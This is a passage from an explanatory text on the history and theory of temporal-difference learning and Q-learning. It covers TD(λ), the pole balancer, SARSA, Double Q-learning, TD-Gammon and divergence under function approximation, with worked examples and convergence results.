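When we write out the right-hand side, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the rewards and −V(Sₜ) remain. This is exact only if the estimates stay fixed during the episode. Monte Carlo estimation therefore corrects a state's value using all the TD errors from that state onward, while the simple TD method uses only the first.

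Sutton's TD(λ) covers the range between them. It multiplies each later error by an additional factor λ, from 0 to 1, for every step of delay:

change in V(Sₜ) = α[δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …]

With λ = 0 this is the simple TD method, also written TD(0), and with λ = 1 it is Monte Carlo estimation. In the unlucky episode, an agent whose estimates are all zero and that uses λ = 0.5 lowers its estimate of A by 0.1, B by 0.045 and C by 0.020.

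A program can add up this sum as the errors arrive by keeping a number for each state, called an eligibility trace. The trace rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ on every step. Each new TD error then changes every state's value in proportion to that state's trace. This spreads the computation evenly over the episode, and the program doesn't have to store the sequence of states, even when λ = 1.

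### The pole balancer

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described two simple learning elements that used TD errors to balance a pole in simulation. The pole was hinged to the top of a cart on a short track. At every time step, the program observed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A decoder assigned each combination of these four values to one of 162 regions, and the program pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. The program had no equations for the cart or the pole. Its reward was −1 when the pole fell past a set angle or the cart reached the end of the track, and 0 on every other step.

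Donald Michie and Roger Chambers had already designed a learning program for this task, called BOXES. In each region, it recorded how long the pole stayed up after a push to the left or right, and it came to prefer the push followed by the longer time. But BOXES learned only when the pole fell. Politis and Licata (1983) point out in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* that its learning therefore slowed as its balancing improved.

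Barto and colleagues solved this problem by dividing the work between two elements. The "adaptive critic element" learned a prediction p for each region, which was an estimate of its value. After each step it computed

δ = r + γ · p(new region) − p(old region)

and used this TD error to correct its predictions for recently visited regions, with a fading trace to determine how much each one changed. The "associative search element" chose the pushes. It held one weight per region, added random noise, and pushed one way if the sum was positive or zero and the other way if it was negative. A second kind of trace recorded which push the element had recently made in each region. A positive δ made those pushes more likely and a negative δ made them less likely.

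Researchers now call these two parts the critic and the actor. Both learned from the same δ, so the actor received useful feedback on almost every step instead of only when the pole fell. The pole balancer is an early actor-critic system, and the mathematical theory of such systems came later.

The critic's predictions became negative near a fall because the only nonzero reward was the −1 for falling. If the pole falls on the k-th step from now, the return is −γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, that is −1 for a fall on the next step, −0.387 for a fall on the tenth and −0.006 for a fall on the fiftieth. The predictions started at zero, and the first fall produced an error of −1, which lowered the predictions for the regions just before it. After that, moving from a region with prediction 0 into one with prediction −0.5 gave δ = −0.45, which discouraged the last few pushes even though the pole was still up.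 Moving back out gave δ = +0.5, so the actor learned from recoveries as well as from falls.

This is an early case in which a negative value marked danger. It worked because no reward was ever positive, so a good prospect could not offset a likely fall, and because the discount factor made a near fall count for more than a distant one. With γ = 1, every region from which the pole was certain to fall eventually would have had the same value, −1. It was still hard to judge danger from the sign alone, since nearly every region the agent had explored had a slightly negative prediction. A region could have a prediction of exactly zero just because the agent had never visited it.

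The new system kept the pole up for more than 60,000 steps before the end of its hundredth trial. That is more than twenty minutes at fifty steps per second, the rate in the 1985 follow-up. Politis and Licata report that the BOXES strategy averaged about 4,000 steps after a hundred trials.

Politis and Licata also wrote their own version of the two-element system. They reported an error in the original program, and when they corrected it, the system could no longer learn because the pole reached its limit within a single time step. They therefore lengthened the pole from 25 centimetres to 10 metres. In a typical run with the longer pole, the system passed 10,000 steps without a fall on its 28th trial, and runs with different random noise gave similar curves. Their result supports the learning method, but on an easier task, because a longer pole falls more slowly.

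### Sutton's random walk

The pole balancer worked, but its success didn't show how much TD learning had contributed, because the actor and the critic were learning at the same time. Sutton's 1988 paper studied prediction alone. Its main experiment used a random walk along a row of seven cells, much like the corridor with a coin-tossing agent. Each walk started in the middle cell, moved left or right with equal probability, and ended at either edge. The outcome was 1 at the right edge and 0 at the left, without discounting. The value of a cell was therefore the probability of finishing on the right, which is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 for the five inner cells from left to right.

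Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and applied TD(λ) with seven values of λ from 0 to 1. He measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the learned and true probabilities. In the first experiment, the program went through each training set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. The error was largest at λ = 1, fell rapidly as λ decreased, and was smallest at λ = 0. The standard error of each average was only about 0.01, so chance does not explain the differences.

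This happens because the method with λ = 1 fits the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, including the chance variation in a sample of only ten walks. Sutton proved that TD(0), trained repeatedly on the same data, converges instead to the values we would get by counting how often each transition occurred, treating these frequencies as the true probabilities and solving the Bellman equation for that model. This model is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Building it explicitly takes memory for every pair of states, whereas TD(0) stores one number per state.

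In the second experiment, the program processed each training set only once, with all estimates starting at 0.5. The method with λ = 1 was again the worst at every step size, but the best λ was now about 0.3. TD(0) did less well because it spreads information slowly, as the corridor table shows. After a walk straight to the right edge, it changed only the estimate for the last cell before the edge.

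### Why the estimates converge

Bootstrapping corrects guesses with other guesses, which could seem circular. In 1988 Sutton gave the first proof that a TD method reaches the right values. The proof covers TD(0) in episodic tasks where every episode is certain to end.

For a table of values V, the average effect of one episode is

V ← V + αD(h + TV − V)

T holds the probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, h gives the expected outcome from ending on the next step, and D is a diagonal matrix of the expected number of visits to each state. The change is zero only if V = h + TV, which is the Bellman equation for this task. Subtracting the true values from both sides of the update shows that each episode multiplies the average error by the matrix I − αD(I − T). Sutton proved that the eigenvalues of D(I − T) all have positive real parts, so for a small enough α the average error shrinks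 to zero from any starting table.

The theorem applies to the average values of the estimates, but with a constant step size the estimates themselves keep fluctuating with the latest episodes. Within a few years, other researchers extended the proof to every λ and showed that a slightly modified method converges with probability one. Sutton's proof also assumes that the program can set each state's value independently, as a table allows. When states share weights, as in a neural network, TD learning can fail to converge.

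### Bias and variance

A Monte Carlo return is correct on average, but it is affected by every chance event up to the end of the episode. A TD target, Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁), is affected by the chance events of only one step, but it is biased if the next state's estimate is wrong. In cell B, with exact estimates for A and C, the TD targets have a standard deviation of about 0.22, roughly half that of the returns. If all estimates are zero, every TD target from B is 0, so the targets have no variance but are always wrong by 0.729. Raising λ reduces the dependence on other estimates but usually adds noise, so the best setting often lies between 0 and 1.

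More experience removes this kind of bias because the estimates for the next states also improve, but it does not remove bias that arises when the state description leaves something out. Sutton illustrates both cases with a board game, simplified here to ten recorded games. All ten pass through the same bad-looking position, and nine end in defeat. The tenth, the only one to reach that position through a new position, ends in victory. Monte Carlo estimation gives the new position a winning probability of 1. TD(0), trained repeatedly on the ten games, gives it 0.1, the estimated value of the bad position that followed.

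If the victory was luck, 0.1 is the better estimate, since it draws on all ten games. But if the bad position always leads to victory when reached from the new one, perhaps because the program's description of the board omits some advantage, then 1 is correct, and more games won't bring TD(0)'s estimate to 1. The program treats two different situations as the same position, and TD learning passes their average value back to every position that leads there.

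In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen and colleagues (2024) used this weakness to test whether a state description is complete. The λ-discrepancy is the difference between the values that TD learning reaches with two settings of λ, such as 0 and 1. If the state has the Markov property, both settings lead to the same values, so a discrepancy that persists with unlimited data means the description is incomplete. Allen and colleagues also trained agents with a memory to reduce the discrepancy, and these agents did better on tasks with hidden information. The test misses a few problems with hidden information because their discrepancy is zero.

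### Dopamine and the TD error

Sutton noted in 1988 that animals might use a TD method in Pavlovian conditioning, as when a dog learns that a bell precedes food. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, found a close match in recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the cue instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the expected time. A TD error would likewise be positive for unexpected juice, zero for expected juice and negative when expected juice failed to arrive. Jeong and colleagues (2022) challenged this account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, arguing that dopamine in mice better fits a rule in which the animal looks back from a reward to its likely causes.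 Qian and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* that TD learning does explain such data if the model's states also describe the time between trials. Masset and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates. Burke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that mice needed about a tenth as many trials to learn when rewards were ten times further apart, which a TD rule with a fixed step size does not readily explain. The TD error remains a good first description of many dopamine signals, but the brain's states, discount rates and step sizes are more complicated than those in Sutton's model.

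## From 1989: Q-learning and the value of actions

TD learning can give an agent good estimates of state values, but without a model the agent can't use them to choose actions. Suppose an agent in cell B of the corridor has learned that A is worth 0.325 and C is worth 0.931. We can tell from the names "left" and "right" which action leads toward C, but the agent can't, and its table of state values doesn't include where each action leads or how often the floor slips. To compare the two actions, the agent needs the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a), which it doesn't have.

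The pole balancer of 1983 avoided the problem by storing its preferences for each push in a separate element. In his thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Watkins (1989) proposed learning the optimal action values Q∗ directly, because an agent can act greedily on them without a model. However, the agent needs a larger table, with six entries for the corridor instead of three.

### The update rule

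Watkins wanted to know how animals might learn good behaviour from experience. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he read the pole-balancing paper on a flight home from California in 1987 and then looked for a theory that would explain why it worked. He found one in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Dreyfus, but their methods required a known model. Watkins asked what an agent could learn if it lived inside a Markov decision process and saw only one state at a time. The simplest of his answers was Q-learning, which changes one entry of the table after each step:

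Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The expression in brackets is a TD error that uses the best estimated action value in the next state in place of the rewards still to come. This value is zero if the next state is terminal.

The Q-learning rule is a sampled version of the Bellman optimality equation for Q∗. In that equation the maximum is inside the average over next states, so one observed step gives a target that is correct on average for the current table. In the equation for V∗ the maximum is outside the average, so an agent would again need a model to average over the next states of every action before picking the largest result.

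### Six episodes in the corridor

The following table shows some of the action values after each of six episodes, with a step size of 0.5 and all values starting at zero. The last row gives the true optimal values.

| Episode | Moves | Q(A, left) | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) | Q(C, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right from A, slips into Pit | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right from B to C, right to Goal | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
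| 3 | Right from B to C, right to Goal | 0 | −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Left from A into Pit | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Right from A through B and C to Goal | −0.5 | −0.149 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 6 | Right from A through B and C to Goal | −0.5 | 0.128 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Q∗ | | −0.669 | 0.325 | 0.729 | 0.931 |

In the first episode the target is −1, and the estimate moves halfway there, to −0.5. After this slip, going right from A looks worse than going left, which the agent has never tried. The next time it starts in A, in episode 4, it goes left and walks into the Pit. Both actions now have an estimated value of −0.5, and in episode 5 the agent happens to choose right. It reaches B, where the best action value is 0.225, so the target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025. The estimate for going right rises to −0.149, and one more success makes it positive.

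However, the estimate won't settle at 0.325. With a step size of 0.5, the latest outcome always makes up half of the new estimate, so another slip would lower Q(A, right) from 0.128 to −0.436. Even if the agent had the exact value of B, its estimate for going right from A would keep varying, with a standard deviation of about 0.38.

### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the whole table converges to Q∗ with probability one under the following conditions:

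- The states and actions are finite in number, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1. (The result also holds for γ = 1 if every episode is certain to end.)
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

A step size of 1/(k + 1) on the k-th visit to a state-action pair meets the last condition. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the estimate can move any distance, however wrong it was at first. Because their squares have a finite sum, the noise dies out. A constant step size of 0.5 fails because its squares have an infinite sum, and 1/(k + 1)² fails because its sum is finite, so the estimate could stop moving before it reached the right value.

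Watkins had sketched a proof in 1989, but Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, pointed out that it didn't establish convergence with probability one. Their joint proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step the agent has taken. The cards are stacked in order with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial Q values. To play action a in state s, the player goes down through the deck to the first card that shows this pair and tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value and stops.

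The optimal action values of this game equal the entries in the Q-learning table. For example, after the six episodes, the deck has three cards for going right from A. The player uses the newest card with probability 0.5, the next with probability 0.25, and the oldest, which records the slip into the Pit, with probability 0.125. The player receives the initial value of zero with the remaining probability of 0.125. The action is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.405 + 0.25 × 0.2025 − 0.125 × 1 = 0.128, the same as in the table.

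The rest of the proof shows that the game comes to resemble the real process as the deck grows. The conditions on the step sizes make the game's average rewards and transition probabilities converge to the true ones. Discounting makes the effect of all but the first few moves negligible, and a player who starts high enough in the deck is very unlikely to reach the old cards near the bottom during those moves. The game's optimal values therefore converge to Q∗.

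The proof depends on storing the values in a table. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge with other ways of representing them.

### Exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can violate the third condition. Suppose it first tries going left in C but slips right into Goal. Q(C, left) rises to 0.5 while Q(C, right) is still zero. The agent will then keep going left in C as long as that estimate stays above zero, although going left is worth 0.725 and going right is worth 0.931.

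The usual remedy is an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Boltzmann exploration gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, and a "temperature" sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher estimates. A third method starts all the estimates too high, so that untried actions look attractive.

None of these exploration methods works well on every problem. In a teaching example, Watkins puts an ε-greedy agent on a 500-by-500 grid, with initial value estimates that are too low. Partway through learning, the values have spread back from the target only slowly, and the agent has fallen into inefficient "path habits". High initial estimates would prevent this, but they make the agent explore so much that Watkins considers them unsuitable for larger problems. In his view, reinforcement learning "only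 provides half an algorithm", and the other half is the control of exploration.

The agent is free to explore because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the values of the optimal policy from actions chosen by another policy. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the state s and the action a, however the action was chosen. A program can therefore learn from random moves, a person's demonstrations or old records. Watkins and Dayan note that the steps needn't even be consecutive.

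### SARSA and the cliff

In 1994, Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan described a method that differs from Q-learning in one term. Where Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, their method uses the value of the action the agent takes there:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

They called it "modified connectionist Q-learning". Sutton suggested the name now used, SARSA, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action in the formula.

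SARSA is on-policy, so it learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. In the corridor with ε fixed at 0.1, it would value going right from A at 0.291 instead of 0.325, because the agent will sometimes go left by chance later. A proof that SARSA converges therefore has to specify the agent's exploration in more detail than a proof for Q-learning does, as Satinder Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) explain in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*.

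Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Moves always succeed, there is no discounting, and both methods explore with ε = 0.1.

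Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, 13 steps along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 steps if it follows the top row. Yet SARSA earns more reward while learning. In Sutton and Barto's graph, the total reward per episode settles at roughly −25 for SARSA and −50 for Q-learning.

The difference comes from the random moves. The edge path has eleven cells where one of the four actions leads off the cliff. In each of them, an agent with ε = 0.1 picks that action by chance 2.5% of the time, so it falls on about one attempt in four. The Q-learning table gives stepping off the edge a value of −113 (−100 for the fall, then −1 for each of the 13 steps from the start), but the maximum in the update rule ignores that entry and uses the value of continuing along the edge. SARSA's target includes the −113 each time the agent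 steps off the edge, and this lowers the values of the cells beside the cliff until the detour has a higher value.

Q-learning's values are correct for an agent that never moves at random, but this agent does so while it is learning. The difference matters if falls during training cause harm. In a simulator they are harmless, and once exploration stops, the edge path has a return of −13, compared with −17 for the top row. For a robot on a real ledge, SARSA's values are more useful. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up with the edge path.

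A later variant, Expected Sarsa, replaces the value of the next action with the average value of all actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This removes the noise caused by choosing the next action at random. On the cliff task, it did better than both Sarsa and Q-learning over a wide range of step sizes. If the average uses the greedy policy, Expected Sarsa is the same as Q-learning.

### Maximization bias

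The maximum causes another problem, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Take two actions that are both worth 0, and suppose each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 unless both are −1, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is 0.998. Q-learning uses this maximum to update its estimates for earlier states, so those tend to become too high as well.

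In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) demonstrated this overestimation with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or leave the table for a reward of zero. After 100,000 updates to every action, with γ = 0.95 and a step size of 1/k, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, they were still about $9.60. Every bet leads back to the same table, so each overestimate raised the targets for later updates.

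The bias arises because the program uses the same data to choose the best action and to estimate that action's value. Double Q-learning separates these two jobs. It keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which one to update. For Q₁ the rule is:

Q₁(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q₁(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ₂(Sₜ₊₁, a∗) − Q₁(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Here a∗ is the action with the highest Q₁ value in the next state. The update for Q₂ swaps the two tables. In the example with two worthless actions, a lucky +1 in the first table may determine which action is chosen, but the second table's estimate for that action still averages 0. The method doubles the memory but not the computation per step, and van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to Q∗ under conditions like those for Q-learning.

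Double Q-learning can underestimate values. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, and noise makes Q₁ pick the wrong one 10% of the time, the target averages 0.9 instead of 1. Van Hasselt saw no significant underestimation in roulette. In a small grid with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning because it ranked the actions better, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly any closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

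### How many samples Q-learning needs

The convergence theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes. To study this, theorists often assume a simulator that supplies one sample for every state-action pair in each round. They count the samples Q-learning needs to bring every entry within d of Q∗, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This number depends heavily on the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

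Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that Q-learning needs at most about nmH⁴/d² samples for n states and m actions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds grew as H⁵, and one for the simple step size 1/t grew exponentially with H. They also constructed a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs about H⁴/d² rounds with the usual step sizes, so a better proof could not lower the power of H below four for those step sizes.

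An agent that estimates the transition probabilities from the same kind of data and then plans with them needs only about nmH³/d² samples, and no method can do better in the worst case. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning needs about 100 times as many. But storing a full model takes up to n²m numbers, while the Q table takes nm.

The additional factor of H comes from the maximum. With only one action per state, there is nothing to maximise, so Q-learning becomes TD learning and the H³ rate applies. Chen, Chi and colleagues extended the H⁴ bound to every accuracy level in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). Their bound on Q-learning's overestimates is about √H times their bound on its underestimates. More elaborate variants of Q-learning reach the H³ rate for d below 1. It is still unknown whether any method without a model can match the best rate at every accuracy level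 and keep its memory advantage. It was also unclear to Li and colleagues in 2021 whether Double Q-learning needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

An agent that learns from one continuous run can't request equal numbers of samples from every state-action pair, so its progress depends on the pair it visits least. Let μ be the long-run fraction of steps that a fixed behaviour policy spends on that pair. Peng (2026) proved in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* that about H⁴/(μd²) + h steps are enough for d up to 1, where h measures how long the agent may take to get from one state-action pair to another, computed on the run in reverse. If the agent spends 1% of its time in one state and takes one action there 5% of the time, then μ is at most 0.0005, and the first term is at least 2,000 H⁴/d².

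These bounds assume that the behaviour policy stays fixed, whereas an ε-greedy agent changes its behaviour as its estimates change. Rahul Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, proved the first regret bound for ordinary Q-learning in this setting. Regret is the total loss over N steps compared with acting optimally. With Boltzmann exploration, the bound grows almost as fast as N when the best actions are only slightly better than the rest. With a mixture of Boltzmann and ε-greedy exploration, it grows roughly like N^0.9 however small those differences are. Halving the average loss per step could then take about 1,000 times as many steps. Methods that deliberately overvalue rarely tried actions have regret bounds that grow like √N, so four times as many steps are enough to halve the average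 loss.

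## From 1992: approximate values and why they can diverge

Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning requires a table with an entry for every state and action. Such a table is impractical for backgammon, which has more than 10²⁰ positions (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). Large problems need a formula that computes a state's value from a much smaller set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a formula of this kind that played backgammon almost as well as the best humans. Within a few years, other researchers had found problems with as few as two states in which the same learning rule makes the values grow without limit.

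### Sharing weights between states

The simplest formula is linear, like the score in Samuel's checkers program: a weighted sum of the state's features, written x(s). After each step, TD learning changes every weight in proportion to its feature:

w ← w + αδₜ x(Sₜ)

In a neural network, the gradient (the rate at which the estimate changes with each weight) replaces the features. A table is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

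Suppose the corridor's designer replaces the three table entries with one weight, w, so that the estimates for A, B and C are w, 2w and 3w. If the agent follows "always right" and starts equally often in each cell, the average TD(0) update is zero at w = 0.324. The estimates are then 0.324, 0.648 and 0.972, compared with true values of 0.325, 0.729 and 0.931. No single weight fits all three cells exactly, but these estimates are close. Because the cells share a weight, a visit to any of them improves the estimates for the others, so an agent that had never entered A would still have a reasonable estimate for it.

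Because the states share the weight w, an update that improves the estimate for one state can worsen the estimate for another. Suppose w is zero and the agent slips from A into the Pit. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers w by 0.1. This lowers the estimate for C by 0.3, three times as much as the estimate for A, even though C is next to the Goal.

### TD-Gammon

Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network with one layer of hidden units. The input described the board, and the four outputs estimated the chances that White or Black would win a normal game or a "gammon", which counts double. The program included the rules of the game, so it could compute the position that each legal move led to and choose the one with the best expected outcome. It therefore needed only state values, not a table of action values.

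The network chose the moves for both sides and learned from every move with TD(λ). It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 moves in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and to avoid exposing its own. A network with 40 hidden units, whose only input was the number of pieces at each location, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

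Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and these versions played against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 of the program had trained on 1.5 million games, and in 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points. Results over a few dozen games can depend heavily on the dice, but experts also judged the program to be strong. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of its games and considered its positional judgment far better than his own. Top players also gave up a standard opening move after the program's analysis favoured another.

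The value estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but choosing a good move can depend on much smaller differences. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between are nearly alike, so the network's estimates are off by about the same amount for each and still rank them correctly. He also attributes the program's success partly to the dice, which made it explore and ensured that even random play eventually ended. Self-play in games without chance, such as checkers and Go, had sometimes stayed within a narrow range of positions.

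### Improving a policy at the moment of choice

*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025, dating from 1996) describes a way to get better moves from an existing player without retraining it. For each legal move, the computer simulates many games with random dice, called rollouts, using the existing "base" player for both sides. It then makes the move with the best average result. This average estimates the move's action value under the base policy, so choosing the move with the highest average is a single step of policy iteration, applied only to the current position.

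Candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, so a decision took tens of thousands of games and about a million moves by the base player, even though the program dropped unpromising candidates early. The two neural networks with hidden units were too slow for this, so their rollouts stopped after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached, which is bootstrapping again. The table shows the average loss per decision, in points, on about 800 test positions.

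| Base player | Loss alone | Loss with rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Linear, raw board | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Linear, extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 |
| 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 |
| 80 hidden units (TD-Gammon 2.1) | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |

Tesauro and Galperin conclude that rollouts cut the error rate by as much as a factor of five or more. Only the last row exceeds five, and they warn that it may overstate the improvement, because TD-Gammon 2.1 also produced the rollouts used to grade the test. They expected the linear players to come closer to five with longer rollouts. The full-game results don't have this grading problem. In those games, the linear player with the raw board lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, and giving it rollouts cut that loss to 0.01.

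### Divergence with two states

In one example, a single weight w determines the estimated values of two states, X and Y. The feature is 1 in X and 2 in Y, so the estimates are w and 2w. The policy we want to evaluate goes from X to Y and then stays in Y, and every reward is zero. Both true values are therefore zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose the program updates only X, perhaps because its records contain no steps from Y. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the TD error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, so the update is

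w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

The weight w grows by 8% per update, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times as large. Each update moves the estimate for X towards its target but moves the target by more, because raising w by 1 raises the discounted value of Y by 1.8. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

An agent that followed the policy could not keep repeating this transition, because it would stay in Y after reaching it. The TD error in Y is 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w and the feature is 2, so each update there multiplies w by 0.96. The weight shrinks as long as the program updates Y at least twice as often as X. *TD Convergence* (2023) analyses a version in which the agent can leave Y for a terminal state, and finds that there is always some division of updates between the two states that converges. X's share has to get smaller as γ rises.

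### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird had published larger examples in 1995. The version researchers now use most has seven states and two actions. The "solid" action always leads to the seventh state, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the other six at random. All rewards are zero, and γ is usually 0.99. Each state has its own weight, and all seven share an eighth. The estimated value of each of the first six states is the shared weight plus twice the state's own weight. For the seventh state, it is the state's own weight plus twice the shared weight.

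The policy being evaluated always takes the solid action, but the policy that collects the data takes it only one time in seven. To correct for this, the program multiplies each update by the importance ratio, the action's probability under the policy being evaluated divided by its probability under the policy that collects the data. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) gives this ratio as 7 for the solid action and 0 for the dashed one.

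The ratio corrects the choice of action but not how often the agent visits each state. The agent spends equal time in all seven states, whereas under the policy being evaluated it would spend nearly all its time in the seventh. Updates in the first six states raise the shared weight whenever the seventh state's estimated value is higher than theirs. The seventh state's value then rises twice as fast as that weight, and updates there are too rare to bring it back down. With a step size of 0.01, the average updates eventually multiply the weights by about 11 every 1,000 steps. This happens even though there are eight weights for seven states and setting them all to zero gives the exact answer.

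### What on-policy data guarantees

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that linear TD(λ) converges with probability one if the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. They assumed a discount factor below 1, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and linearly independent features. Wang and Zhang removed the last condition in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2026).

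The theorem also limits the error of the result. Let ‖·‖ be the root-mean-square size of a set of values or errors, with each state weighted by the share of time the agent spends in it. Then

‖V_TD − Vπ‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × the smallest error any weights could give

With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for λ = 0, 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1. These are worst cases. In the corridor with one weight, the TD(0) solution has an error of 0.0561, and the lowest error any weight can give is 0.0560.

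For λ = 0, the bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let L be one sweep of the Bellman equation for the policy, and let Π replace any table of values by the closest one that the features can represent. TD(0) settles where V_TD = ΠL V_TD, and the true values satisfy Vπ = L Vπ. A sweep shrinks distances by a factor of γ, and Π never increases them. So

‖V_TD − Vπ‖ ≤ ‖ΠL V_TD − ΠL Vπ‖ + ‖ΠVπ − Vπ‖ ≤ γ‖V_TD − Vπ‖ + ‖ΠVπ − Vπ‖

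Moving the γ term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The proof needs on-policy data because a sweep replaces each state's value with an average over next states. If states are weighted by how often the agent visits them in the long run, the next states have the same weighting, so averaging can't increase the total squared difference. In the example with X and Y, all the weight is on X and every next state is Y, so nothing limits the difference at Y.

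The theorem covers only linear functions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear function for which TD learning diverges even with on-policy data, so TD-Gammon worked without a guarantee of convergence. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves convergence for a theoretical model of two-layer neural networks. The proof relies on a regularization term that stabilises learning but shifts the learned values by a bounded amount.

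### The three causes

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". A linear method can avoid this kind of divergence by giving up any one of the three, but each is hard to do without.

Without approximation, X and Y have separate table entries, so updates in X move its value towards 0.9 times Y's value and stop there. But the table needs an entry for every state, and the program learns nothing about states it hasn't visited. As a compromise, Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 1995 allowing only functions that average stored values. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, object that this seems to require storing many of the training examples, which using a function with few weights was meant to avoid.

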